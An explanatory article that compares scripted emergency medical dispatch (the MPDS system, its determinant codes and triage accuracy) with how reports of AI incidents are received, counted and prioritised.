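# Scripted triage for AI incident reports, modelled on emergency medical dispatch

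## What do emergency dispatchers and receivers of AI incident reports have to decide?

Emergency medical dispatch means answering a call for medical help, questioning the caller, setting a priority, sending help and giving instructions until it arrives. In many ambulance services, the call-taker has no clinical training and works from a script, whose fixed rules turn the caller's answers into a priority code. The most widely used script is the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), which some services call Advanced MPDS (AMPDS).

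An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. Whoever receives a report of one has to judge, from a short and partial account, how serious it is and who should act. Emergency dispatchers have had more than forty years of practice at what looks like a similar task, but it is unclear whether their method would work for AI reports.

Ambulance crews cannot go to every patient at once, so some patients wait, depending on the priority they are given. English ambulance services answered 821,753 emergency calls in March 2026, about 26,500 a day, in an average of three seconds, according to NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026) for that month. Crews saw the patient face to face in 661,327 incidents. In July 2026, according to NHS England, the average response took just under 30 minutes in Category 2, the second most urgent of four groups, and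 an hour and 51 minutes in Category 3. If the call-taker puts a Category 2 patient in Category 3 by mistake, that patient can expect to wait over an hour longer.

The call-taker has to make that choice without seeing the patient. The caller may be panicking or in a different room from the patient, and often does not know which details matter. Asking more questions would help, but the delay could be fatal for someone in cardiac arrest.

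Jeff Clawson, a doctor who had worked on ambulances as a medical student, wrote the first version of MPDS in 1978 as medical consultant to the Salt Lake City Fire Department. Emergency services there had come to see the dispatcher as the "weak link" in the chain of survival, according to EMRA, the American association of emergency medicine residents. Clawson's 29 protocols contained questions to ask, instructions to pass on and codes for the response. They went live in September 1979, hours after the first training class ended, according to *BABY STEPS* (Fraizer, 2013), an article in the journal of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, the body behind MPDS. Clawson (2016), in *SIGNIFICANT SUCCESS*, admits that compliance was "haphazard" until a new fire chief insisted on it. In 1988 the Los Angeles Fire Department, under heavy criticism for mishandling medical calls, was rebuilding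 its dispatching around "Clawson's protocols", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fire Dept. Begins Overhaul of Medical Emergency System*.

The main alternative to a script is criteria-based dispatch, in which trained staff, often nurses or paramedics, follow a guideline but judge for themselves what to ask and how to rank the answers. A script lets a service employ people without clinical training and have them all ask much the same questions, but it gives a call-taker who hears something odd less room to pursue it. According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, some studies found that centres detected cardiac arrest significantly better once they standardised triage and stopped relying solely on a dispatcher's judgment. How consistently dispatchers follow the scripts remains a concern. This evidence is only partly relevant to the choice between scripts and criteria-based dispatch,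 because it compares scripts with unaided judgment rather than with trained staff using a guideline.

Dispatchers also use judgment after the script has finished. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes a service in which local policy sets a priority for every MPDS code. Dispatchers for specialist critical-care teams then scan the running list of calls for any that deserve a closer look.

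### Three steps of triage, and how to count the mistakes

*Does The MPDS Over-Triage?* (Scott and Clawson, 2026) divides triage into evaluation, prioritisation and resource allocation. For example, evaluation might establish that a 50-year-old man has chest pain but is breathing normally and has no other heart symptoms. Prioritisation gives him the MPDS code 10-C-3, an intermediate level. The local ambulance service handles allocation, and might decide that 10-C-3 gets one advanced ambulance, driving without lights and sirens. *Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2000) compares the codes to the diagnosis groups that American hospitals use for billing, which are the same everywhere even though the price for each group differs between hospitals.

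Keeping the steps separate makes it easier to find what went wrong. If a crew arrives with sirens on and finds a patient with indigestion, the fault may lie in the call-taker's questions, the code, or the local rule about what to send for that code.

Overtriage means giving a case a higher priority than it needed, and undertriage means giving it a lower one. For a scale with several tiers, *DispatchRAG* (2026), which presents an AI system that drafts dispatch plans from video of traffic accidents, defines them as predicting a tier above or below the true one. To determine the true tier, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is a later, better-informed judgment such as a paramedic's findings or a hospital diagnosis. The following invented example has 1,000 calls and only two tiers.

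| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Marked not urgent | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the call-taker marked urgent, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases marked non-urgent, here 630 of 900, or 70%. The overtriage rate depends on the denominator. The 270 non-urgent calls marked urgent are 30% of the non-urgent calls, 27% of all calls and 75% of the calls marked urgent. Each figure is correct but means little without its denominator. The undertriage rate varies in the same way, since the ten missed patients are 10% of the urgent cases and under 2% of the calls marked non-urgent.

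The share of false alarms also depends on how many calls are truly urgent. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 calls were urgent, with the script's sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The call-taker would catch nine of the ten but also mark 297 harmless calls as urgent. False alarms would then make up 97% of the calls marked urgent.

Scott and Clawson object to labelling many cases as overtriage. They argue that a patient who was not alert during the call may be fully alert when the crew arrives, and that the code was still a fair reading of the risk at the time. This seems right for a single call, but if the same defence covered every call, nobody could ever show that a code was wrong. Scott and Clawson don't go that far. They hold that patients with higher codes are more likely, in aggregate, to have serious conditions, which a study can check. They also think occasional overtriage is acceptable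 but undertriage never is. Clawson is defending his own invention. When ambulances are scarce, overtriage also harms people, because the 270 needless urgent responses in the table occupy crews that others are waiting for.

### Who reports an AI incident, and to whom

People who report harm from AI, unlike emergency callers, don't all contact the same place or want the same thing. A report may come from a user who lost money to a cloned voice, a relative who found the chat logs, an employee, the developer's own staff or a journalist. These reports are needed even with automated monitoring. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that providers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, and then depend entirely on the people affected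 to report them. Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of their paper on AI incident reporting, mention a parallel from medicine, an emergency-room study in which staff identified most new incidents but reports from patients and families helped to find others.

The receiver may be a developer, a regulator or a public database. Users would naturally complain to the developer, but Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) that not all developers have a channel for reports of harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was. By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. California's law also creates a public hotline. New York has since adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident" in its own law.

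Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and derived seven dimensions on which reporting systems can vary. The options below are theirs, and the examples come from their paper and from Sidhu and colleagues.

| Dimension | Options | How channels differ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Pilots' confidential reports serve learning; data-breach reports to US state attorneys general serve accountability |
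| Who submits and receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | California hears from developers and, by hotline, from the public |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Most safety channels do not take reports of rights violations |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazards, situations (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near misses, harm events | The EU's duty mainly covers harm that has happened; the AI Incident Database also takes near misses |
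| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Anyone may submit to the database; EU law obliges AI providers to report |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | NASA removes identities from aviation reports; companies under a mandate mostly report openly or in confidence |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | A database can publish; a regulator can also penalise |

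These choices change the sorting job. A channel that accepts near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) will receive mostly near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, which is close to the mix in the second version of the invented example. The goals also conflict, since people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

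Wei and Heim also caution that a reporting scheme that works in one field may attract few participants in another. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, has received over two million reports since 1975. A scheme for American railways followed the same model, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

Whatever the channel, the receiver first has to decide whether the report describes an incident, which dispatchers rarely have to argue about. Within two years of its launch, the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit, had a backlog of submissions that failed its criteria. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category of "issues" to hold them. The receiver must also decide whether the event is new. Ten calls about one motorway crash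 plainly describe one event, but Sidhu and colleagues regard it as an open problem whether the same model failing in the same way for people in ten countries counts as one incident or ten.

Receivers must also decide who should handle a report. Raunak and Cihon (2026) of the US standards agency NIST propose in *AI Incident Management* to separate attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. The distinction helps with routing, because a security team can often patch a vulnerability but may have little to offer a user whose chatbot has fed a delusion. In May 2026 NIST was still planning its guidance on how to respond to either kind. There is no settled way to judge severity either. Sidhu and colleagues find no standardised classification of AI incidents and ask whether triage should have a common standard at all. Of the dispatcher's tasks, AI incident reporting does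 a good deal of evaluation and has various local attempts at prioritisation, but it has few resources to allocate.

### How many reports there are

Counts of AI incidents confuse reports with incidents. In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an event that one or more reports describe, and a report is typically a news item with an author, a publication date and a web address. The data fields in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) show this distinction. The database's founder put the total at 6,173 reports in May 2026, and his talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) covers what he learned from them.

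Incident numbers had reached 1470 at the end of April (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), with about four reports per incident. By the end of July, they had reached 1618.

That is 148 new incidents in three months, fewer than two a day, compared with 26,000 a day for English ambulances. The number is a poor measure of how much harm AI does. Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, warns that clusters in the data partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, a run of entries from Kosovo appeared because he went back through the local press there. The OECD's separate monitor, which is based on news coverage, listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026, but it counts differently, so the two totals aren't comparable.

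Companies probably hold far more reports internally. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes user complaints and bug reports as "incident analogues" that many firms already collect. He thinks companies avoid the word "incident" for legal reasons, because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand frank written records of harm in court. Outsiders therefore cannot count the reports in the queue that most resembles a dispatcher's.

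### Where the comparison strains

No published scheme seems to have adapted dispatch codes to AI incidents, based on searches of the web and preprints, though a developer could be using one internally. Wei and Heim considered 22 industries and chose nine, dropping emergency services. They also excluded systems that exist mainly for emergency response. These exclusions were sensible for a study of how institutions learn from incidents, but they mean that the study doesn't examine the dispatcher's side of the comparison.

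Emergency dispatch and AI incident reporting differ most in what happens after the call or report. In England in June 2026, responders took an average of 8 minutes 5 seconds to reach patients in Category 1, the most urgent group, according to NHS England, and a trained person could then examine the patient. Some AI incidents can also be inspected in person. When a robotaxi struck two pedestrians in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, someone could go to the street and examine the vehicle.

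Other AI harms have no scene to visit. Atherton's list for May to July includes hiring software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret, so an applicant might have seen only a rejection. It also includes Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Someone who never got a warning has no obvious reason to report an AI system, and the event entered the database more than three years later. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that a long incident may involve several AI systems that change while it continues. Some of the harms they index are visible only in the aggregate and involve no technical fault.

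Receivers of AI incident reports often have no one to question. An emergency call-taker can ask whether the patient is breathing, but an editor working from a news article has only what the journalist wrote. Even someone willing to answer questions may not know how many other people the system harmed. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the facts that are hard to establish at the time of reporting.

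This affects how anyone could check whether the sorting was good. An ambulance service can, with some effort, fill in a table like the invented one above, because crews and hospitals find out which patients were truly urgent. People may never find out which column the report about the hiring software belonged in.

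## How does a call-taker without medical training reach a priority code?

Suppose a woman calls for an ambulance because her 58-year-old husband has chest pain. The call-taker follows a protocol meant to establish what sort of evaluation and instructions a patient needs, not to make a diagnosis, as a reply to a dispatcher in the IAED Journal explains.

The call-taker first asks for the address and a callback number, then asks what happened and whether the patient is awake and breathing. Every caller gets these opening questions, which MPDS users call case entry. The call-taker then picks one of several dozen complaint protocols, here the one for chest pain, and reads out its key questions. The answers lead to a determinant code, and the call-taker then tells the caller what to do until the crew arrives. Berlin's fire service handles calls in a similar order, according to *Quo vadis joint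 emergency dispatch system?*, and can send a first vehicle as soon as the call-taker has the address and suspects a cardiac arrest.

### Where the script stops early

In a cardiac arrest, the call-taker skips most of the script because, according to Fraizer, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with every minute without chest compressions and a defibrillator. If the caller describes someone who is unconscious and not breathing at all, the opening answers alone give the code 9-E-1, at the highest level, Echo. Protocol 9, for cardiac arrest and death, has no required key questions when the patient has only just collapsed, so the call-taker can send help and go straight to the instructions for compressions. Its key questions are for callers who describe a possible death, either expected or already obvious.

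Another code, 9-E-2, covers an unconscious patient whose breathing is uncertain. People in cardiac arrest often gasp for the first few minutes, and callers can mistake this for breathing. MPDS therefore lists descriptions, such as gasping or barely breathing, that call-takers should treat as signs of an arrest in anyone unconscious. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 375 Western Australian calls with one of these two codes and sorted the callers' words into 23 groups. In 56 calls the caller was unsure about the breathing, and crews confirmed an arrest in 43 of them. Even when the caller had said at some point that the patient was breathing, 22 of 32 patients were in arrest. Treating doubt as an arrest was usually right in these calls, but the study included only calls that already had an arrest code, so it could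 not measure how many arrests call-takers miss because a caller chose different words.

The order of the opening questions matters too. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* describes version 12.1 of MPDS, in which call-takers asked what the problem was before asking about consciousness and breathing. The review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* cites research in which dispatchers took longer to recognise a cardiac arrest if they pursued the caller's complaint first. English services that use MPDS now ask three quick questions before starting it: whether the patient is breathing, whether they are awake and whether their breathing is noisy.

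Callers, however, usually ring to say what happened. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 English calls about patients who were alive when the call began but went into cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. In half of them, the caller tried to explain why they were calling while the call-taker was still asking the quick questions. One caller, asked whether the patient was breathing normally, said yes and then began to explain that the patient had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker accepted the yes and cut in with the next question. Accepting such an answer is risky because call-takers may not return to the patient's breathing later in the call. Kirby and colleagues picked some of the calls because the triage may have gone badly, so the one-half figure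 is not an estimate for emergency calls in general.

Sometimes an ambulance leaves before the call-taker has chosen a complaint protocol. In *Cross-sectional study of the prehospital management of adult patients*, Dickson, Taylor and colleagues (2016) examined the records of 132 suspected seizures in Sheffield in May 2012. The service sent an ambulance a median of 41 seconds after the call came in, but call-takers entered a protocol at a median of 125 seconds. To meet its response-time targets, the service was sending vehicles based on the free text the call-taker had typed so far.

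The seizure had stopped by the time the crew arrived in 123 of the 132 cases. Dickson and colleagues suggest that call-takers who stayed on the line for about three more minutes could often confirm that the patient was breathing again, which would let the service lower the priority. They also considered sending the ambulance slightly later, but warn that this could harm the few patients who are in cardiac arrest or whose seizure does not stop. The timings come from a single service and are now old. Still, in these calls an ambulance had already been sent by the time the code was assigned, so the code could only change the response.

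### Choosing the complaint

Choosing a protocol for the man with chest pain is easy, but in other calls it can be the hardest step. A wrong choice leads the call-taker to ask the wrong questions. Patterson, who chairs the medical standards council of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, thinks the question about what happened is perhaps the most important in MPDS. Callers leave things out or offer a diagnosis instead of describing what happened. If the first answer is unclear, the call-taker has to ask again.

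The call-taker then chooses a protocol using rules ranked by priority. Danger at the scene comes first, and the call-taker picks the protocol that deals with it best, even if another would suit the patient's injury better. The way an injury happened comes next. A caller may report only a broken leg, but if the patient fell a long way, the call-taker uses the falls protocol because such a fall can cause injuries that nobody has noticed yet. For an illness, the call-taker goes by the main symptom unless the caller also mentions a priority symptom, such as chest pain or trouble breathing. If a woman has both stomach and chest pain, the call-taker uses the chest-pain protocol even if her stomach hurts more.

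Patterson warns call-takers against applying these rules to single words. In one of his examples, a mother calls because her 12-year-old son, who is allergic to peanuts, has come into contact with them and is having trouble breathing. Trouble breathing is a priority symptom, but the breathing protocol lacks questions and instructions that matter for this boy. The allergy protocol covers both problems. In another example, a man says that his wife fell in the kitchen. When the call-taker asks again, he explains that she was doing the dishes, he was in the next room and heard her fall, and she isn't responding. An ordinary fall from standing is very unlikely to knock someone out, so the call-taker should suspect that she fell because her heart stopped.

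To handle these calls correctly, the call-taker needs a little clinical knowledge that the script doesn't fully replace, such as that an allergic reaction can affect breathing and that a sudden collapse suggests a cardiac arrest. Patterson accepts this, and says people will always have to interpret what callers tell them. He is asked every day to settle arguments about which protocol to use, and even the reviewers who check recorded calls sometimes disagree.

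The rules also change. Before version 14, a call-taker on the falls protocol who learned that the patient had fainted had to switch to the fainting protocol. Call-takers can now stay on the falls protocol as long as the caller reports an injury (Barrus, 2024, *Updates To MPDS Version 14*). Version 14 came out in April 2023 after more than seven years of work (IAED Journal, 2023), but smaller revisions have followed. The State of Maine's *EMD Committee Minutes* (2026) record that dispatchers at Penobscot learned of a new change to the rules on falls and faints only through feedback on their calls. The change came in a minor update, which staff are more likely to miss.

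### Taking a code apart

In the code 12-D-2, 12 is the protocol for convulsions and seizures, D is the Delta level, and 2 is the descriptor for continuous or multiple seizures. Clawson and Dernocoeur, whose textbook covers version 11.1, from 2001, say that the descriptors within each level run roughly from more to less significant.

Clawson and Dernocoeur explain that the six levels combine how quickly help must arrive with how skilled the crew must be. The levels therefore don't simply rank patients by how ill they are. A Bravo patient might need a basic crew quickly, while a Charlie patient might need an advanced crew that can drive at normal speed, though each service decides what to send.

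Some codes end in a suffix, such as 27-D-3s for a stabbing and 27-D-3g for a gunshot wound. The medical part of the code is the same, but the suffix passes the type of weapon to the dispatch computer, because a gun is dangerous from much further away than a knife. Suffixes can also carry medical detail. The Northern Ireland Ambulance Service's *CFR Codeset* (2022), a list of codes for community first responders, has five versions of the code for a choking patient who is not alert, depending on whether the person choked on food, sweets, a liquid, an object or something unknown.

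Version 11.1 had 296 codes, and in February 2026 Scott and Clawson put the total at about 900, or nearly 3,300 with suffixes. The numbering has also changed. A diabetic patient who is not alert is coded 13-C-1 in the Northern Irish list, which uses version 13.1, and 13-C-2 in Scott and Clawson's article, so anyone comparing codes from different years needs to know the version. More codes allow a finer description of patients, but they don't by themselves make the priorities more accurate.

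### How one answer changes the code

MPDS treats chest pain more seriously from the age of 35. Fraizer explains that every chest-pain patient of that age or over gets a Charlie or Delta code because of the risk of a heart attack. If the 58-year-old man is breathing normally and has no other heart symptom, his code is 10-C-3. Any one of five other findings gives him a Delta code. The Delta codes below follow the Northern Irish list.

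| What the caller reports along with the chest pain | Code |
|---|---|
| Normal breathing, no other heart symptom | 10-C-3 |
| Not alert | 10-D-1 |
| Difficulty speaking between breaths | 10-D-2 |
| Changing colour | 10-D-3 |
| Clammy, or in a cold sweat | 10-D-4 |
| A previous heart attack or angina | 10-D-5 |

If the patient's wife says he is in a cold sweat, his priority code changes from 10-C-3 to 10-D-4. The call-taker doesn't need to know that sweating makes a heart attack more likely, because the people who wrote the protocol have already taken that into account.

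Age also affects the codes for seizures. Dickson and colleagues list the codes for all 178 suspected seizures in Sheffield that month, before excluding any. Call-takers gave 12-D-2, for continuous or multiple seizures, to 76 patients. Another 47 patients, who had stopped fitting and were definitely breathing, got the much lower code 12-A-1. When the call-taker could not verify effective breathing, patients of 35 and over got 12-D-4 (30 calls) and younger ones got 12-B-1 (15 calls). Older patients presumably get the higher code because they are more likely to be in cardiac arrest when they collapse.

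The same answer to the alertness question can lead to different codes, depending on the complaint. A diabetic patient who is not alert gets 13-C-2, but a patient who is not alert after a suspected head injury or other trauma gets 30-D-3. Scott and Clawson explain that the diabetic patient may have low blood sugar, which an advanced crew can correct by giving sugar into a vein, while the injured patient may have severe head trauma and need a scan or surgery quickly. The call-taker chooses the protocol a minute before asking about alertness, so a mistake in that choice can put the patient in the wrong level even if every later answer is correct.

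According to Fraizer's *Completely Alert?*, all but six of the protocols include the question about alertness, but its position varies. On the assault protocol, call-takers first ask where the attacker is and whether there are weapons. On some others, they first ask what caused an injury, because the answer may immediately produce a top Delta code or show that they need a different protocol.

Callers often find it hard to say whether someone is fully alert, and may reply that the patient is a bit lethargic. The call-taker can then read out a standard clarification that asks whether the patient is responding as expected, but only if the caller has not understood the original question, because reading both versions together would confuse people. If the caller still doesn't give a clear yes, the call-taker records a no.

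### Overriding the recommendation and instructing the caller

A call-taker who thinks the chest-pain patient sounds worse than his code suggests may send a higher response than the local service recommends for that code, but may not send a lower one on a suspicion of indigestion. Clawson and Dernocoeur allow a lower response only if the patient's symptoms or situation have improved since the call-taker reached the code. An override changes the response but not the code.

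The rules for unclear answers also favour the higher priority. An unconscious patient whose breathing is uncertain counts as a cardiac arrest, and a patient who may or may not be alert counts as not alert. Together with the override rule, they leave call-takers little freedom to lower a priority, which leads to some overtriage.

Once help is on the way, the call-taker gives instructions that depend on the complaint. Barrus describes how, in version 14, callers helping at a birth warm the room and put the baby against the mother's skin under a dry towel and blanket. Someone who has swallowed a button battery should take a tablespoon of honey every ten minutes, which slows the damage to the tissue. In a cardiac arrest, the call-taker gives instructions before taking many of the other details. Perera, Birnie and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten call-takers in Western Australia for *If you miss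 that first step in the chain of survival*. One praised the software for letting them jump ahead to compressions and fill in the rest of the record afterwards. Others said that the instructions come in one long block and that callers under stress miss parts of it. One call-taker reads the whole block aloud, then repeats it in small steps.

### Guidelines instead of scripts

King County, in Washington State, developed its guidelines for criteria-based dispatch in 1989 and introduced them in 1990. The county's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program* prescribes one set of questions for all callers. Dispatchers then ask what they think is useful and compare the patient's symptoms, or how the injury happened, with lists of criteria for each level of response.

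Danish dispatchers, who use guidelines, begin a call in much the same way as dispatchers who use scripts. They first establish what the problem is and whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, according to *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*. If they can rule out a cardiac arrest, they follow a flowchart with 38 main categories and assign a priority level from A to E.

Geneva relies much more on its staff. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* (Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues, 2020) describes the dispatchers there as nurses and paramedics with at least five years of field experience. They chose from 53 symptoms, of which only 11 had a specific protocol at the time. For the other 42, they used their own knowledge and experience to pick one of five levels, which a recruit with a few weeks of training could hardly do.

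Sweden's emergency operator employs both nurses and people without formal medical education, and gives all of them six months of training and certification. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017) tested two guidelines with 53 of these telecommunicators, only eight of them registered nurses. The guidelines were the Medical Index, in use since 1997, and a prototype named RETTS-A. Trained actors phoned in 26 scenarios drawn from real calls, and each telecommunicator used one guideline for 13 calls and the other for the remaining 13. Eight experts had agreed on the correct priorities in advance.

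Across 1,293 calls, the telecommunicators chose the correct priority in 54% of those they handled with the Medical Index and 48% of those they handled with RETTS-A. They gave too low a priority to 23% of the RETTS-A calls, compared with 6% of the Medical Index calls.

The ranking is weak evidence of which guideline is better. All the participants had worked with the Medical Index, but their only preparation for RETTS-A was some reading material and a half-hour meeting. RETTS-A also has four priority levels to the Medical Index's three, so there are more ways to get the answer wrong. When the researchers merged its top two levels, its share of correct priorities rose to 66%, well ahead of the Medical Index. The scores were low partly because the researchers left the most obvious emergencies out of the scenarios. Nobody in the study used MPDS, so the results cannot show whether a script would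 have done better.

### What call-takers still do for themselves

The ambulance service in Western Australia, where Perera and colleagues held their interviews, gives new call-takers six weeks of training and then eight weeks of supervised work. They can rely on the script for most clinical decisions. It specifies what to ask about a given complaint, which answers matter and how urgent each answer is. Each shift also usually has two paramedics they can consult.

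The ten call-takers mostly liked the script. One said callers no longer had to be lucky enough to reach someone with the right background knowledge. Another felt the script protected staff if a coroner later investigated a death. Both points seem fair, but the interviews were about cardiac arrest, where the script is most definite. One participant called arrests the easiest calls because "that's when the protocol actually works".

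Even in those calls, the script depends on what the call-taker hears. Callers may describe an unconscious patient as asleep but not responding, or as snoring or making a noise like a fish. One experienced call-taker described listening for what people leave out, and pressing for more when an answer didn't seem right. Another warned that staff can overlook severe bleeding in their hurry to start compressions.

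The script's wording sometimes confuses callers. To check a patient's breathing, call-takers have the caller signal every time the patient takes a breath, and callers often misunderstand the instruction. One call-taker suggested telling them first to watch the chest or stomach rise and fall. Call-takers also have to improvise when a caller can't get a heavy patient onto the floor, because no script can cover every situation.

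Call-takers should still follow the script. According to the review of emergency calls, poor adherence to the protocol is one of the main reasons dispatchers miss cardiac arrests, and in some cases they never asked about breathing. Simulation training improved recognition of cardiac arrest. Training has to teach people both to ask every question and to notice when an answer doesn't fit. The call-taker who accepted that a woman was breathing normally had asked the right question, but moved on too soon and talked over the caller's account of her fall.

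## What does a priority code decide?

Clawson and Dernocoeur write in the MPDS textbook that the levels, which combine the speed of the response with the skill of the responders, "do not indicate the severity of a situation". So when a cold sweat moves the chest-pain patient's code from Charlie to Delta, the change is not a judgment that he is sicker.

### Speed and skill

Clawson and Dernocoeur arrange the levels on a grid by the crew's speed and skill. A crew drives either HOT, with lights and sirens, or COLD, without them. A basic life support crew can splint, bandage and do chest compressions, while an advanced crew can also do things like inject drugs into a vein. In their example service, the levels from Alpha to Delta fill the four cells.

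| | Basic crew | Advanced crew |
|---|---|---|
| HOT | Bravo | Delta |
| COLD | Alpha | Charlie |

The service has more basic crews than advanced ones, so a basic crew is usually closer to a Bravo call. That crew can ask for an advanced crew if the patient needs one. A Charlie call gets a more skilled crew than a Bravo call but a slower response, so the two codes are not steps on a scale from mild to grave.

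The other two levels, Omega and Echo, lie outside the grid. An Omega call may need no ambulance at all. The example service passes some poisoning calls to a poison control centre, and sends a crew without urgency to help uninjured people up after a fall. Echo is for patients who are dying at the time of the call. The service sends the closest vehicle HOT, even if it is a ladder truck or a police car with a defibrillator, and advanced crews follow, also HOT. According to IAED Journal's *Response NOW* (2018), the first responders to an Echo call need only basic life support training and an understanding of how to enter a scene safely. The first person to reach an Echo patient may therefore be less skilled than the crew sent to a Charlie call, because the patient can't wait for a more skilled responder.

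### Reading the letters as severity

Later descriptions often reduce the grid to a single scale. NEMSIS's *eDispatch_v3.xsd*, part of the national data standard for American ambulance records, recommends recording Echo and Delta as critical, Charlie and Bravo as emergent, Alpha as lower acuity and Omega as non-acute. This groups Bravo with Charlie, although Bravo calls for speed and Charlie for skill. *Dispatch Decisions and Emergency Medical Services Response*, a study of seizures, describes the letters as being in "quasi-escalating priority". Even the journal of the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch has matched the letters to the five severity levels that Canadian emergency departments use. In that article, Fraizer's *Out-Of-Hospital Acuity*, Bravo falls among the less urgent and non-urgent patients.

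In *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025) describe the code's letter as showing the severity of the call, from Alpha (least severe) to Echo (most severe). Quebec has its own priority scale, but for comparison they also scored the standard MPDS levels, counting Charlie, Delta and Echo as urgent and Alpha and Bravo as non-urgent. They then checked whether the crew had judged that the patient needed to get to hospital promptly. On the textbook's grid, the line between Bravo and Charlie separates basic crews from advanced ones, so they were testing a distinction in crew skill by how quickly patients needed to reach hospital.

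The Academy replied within weeks. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) object in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* that the three "urgent" levels differ fundamentally. For example, the standard response to 10-C-3, a Charlie code, is a single advanced ambulance driving COLD. They are right about Charlie, but the Academy has also helped to blur the grid. Scott and Clawson report that more and more services send every Bravo response COLD, and they say this appears to be very safe. In those services the levels do form a line, from a basic crew driving COLD (Alpha and Bravo) to an advanced crew driving COLD (Charlie) to an advanced crew driving HOT (Delta).

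The Academy also maintains that patients with higher codes are, as a group, sicker. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out-of-Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (Levy, Crowe and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 1.7 million responses by eight American ambulance systems. The systems' medical directors or their deputies voted on which treatments and hospital diagnoses were time-critical, meaning roughly that minutes could decide the outcome. The hospital figures below cover only the 543,883 patients whom crews took to hospital and whose results the researchers could obtain.

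| Level | Needed time-critical treatment from the crew (% of responses) | Had a time-critical outcome in the emergency department (% of patients with hospital data) |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Alpha | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Bravo | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| Charlie | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Delta | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Echo | 37.7 | 31.3 |

Both columns rise at every step, so the Academy's claim holds on average. But Bravo, Charlie and Delta are close together in the hospital column, and these three levels made up more than 70% of the responses.

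Outcomes also differ widely between complaints with the same priority letter. Among patients with an Alpha code for an allergic reaction, 37% of those with hospital data had a time-critical outcome, far above the Delta average. Fewer than 1% of patients with a Charlie code for abdominal pain needed time-critical treatment from the crew. Almost half of patients with a Delta code for an overdose needed such treatment, but in 88% of those cases a basic crew could have given all of it. The Delta code would send these patients an advanced crew, but they mostly need someone with basic training who arrives fast. A service that relied on the letter alone would choose the wrong response for all three groups.

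### Who decides what to send

According to the textbook, services should not rely on the letter alone. The Academy's College of Fellows sets the codes, and no service may move a code to another level. Anyone who thinks a code is wrong can submit a formal proposal, and version 11.0 included the results of more than 400 proposals. Each service decides what to send for each code, under its medical director and local committees.

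Clawson and Dernocoeur advise starting with one baseline response for each level, then going through the protocols and making exceptions. For example, the code 3-D-5, for an attack by an exotic animal, can have a different response from the other Delta codes on its protocol and still be a Delta code. They want services to write down the reason for every exception, because a court may later use the document as the standard for judging the service. They also warn against naming responses after the levels, because this leads to orders such as "send a BRAVO response for an ALPHA determinant code".

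Wales and England both use MPDS but have given several codes different priorities. Before a revision planned for October 2022, Red, Amber 1 and Amber 2 in Wales corresponded to Categories 1, 2 and 3 in England, according to a comparison by the Welsh Ambulance Service.

| Code | Patient | Wales | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-D-2 | Continuous or multiple seizures | Amber 1 | Category 1 |
| 23-D-2 | Unconscious after an overdose or poisoning | Red | Category 2 |
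| 10-C-3 | Chest pain, breathing normally, aged 35 or over | Amber 1 | Category 3 |

Wales ranked the overdose and the chest pain higher than England did but the seizures lower, so neither country was consistently more cautious. Wales also decided how fast to respond separately from what skills to send. According to *Welsh Ambulance Services NHS Trust (WAST) provider update* (Baglole, Edwards and colleagues, 2022), each MPDS code led to a colour for the priority and a separate code for what to send, such as an ambulance, a rapid response car, an advanced paramedic or a telephone assessment.

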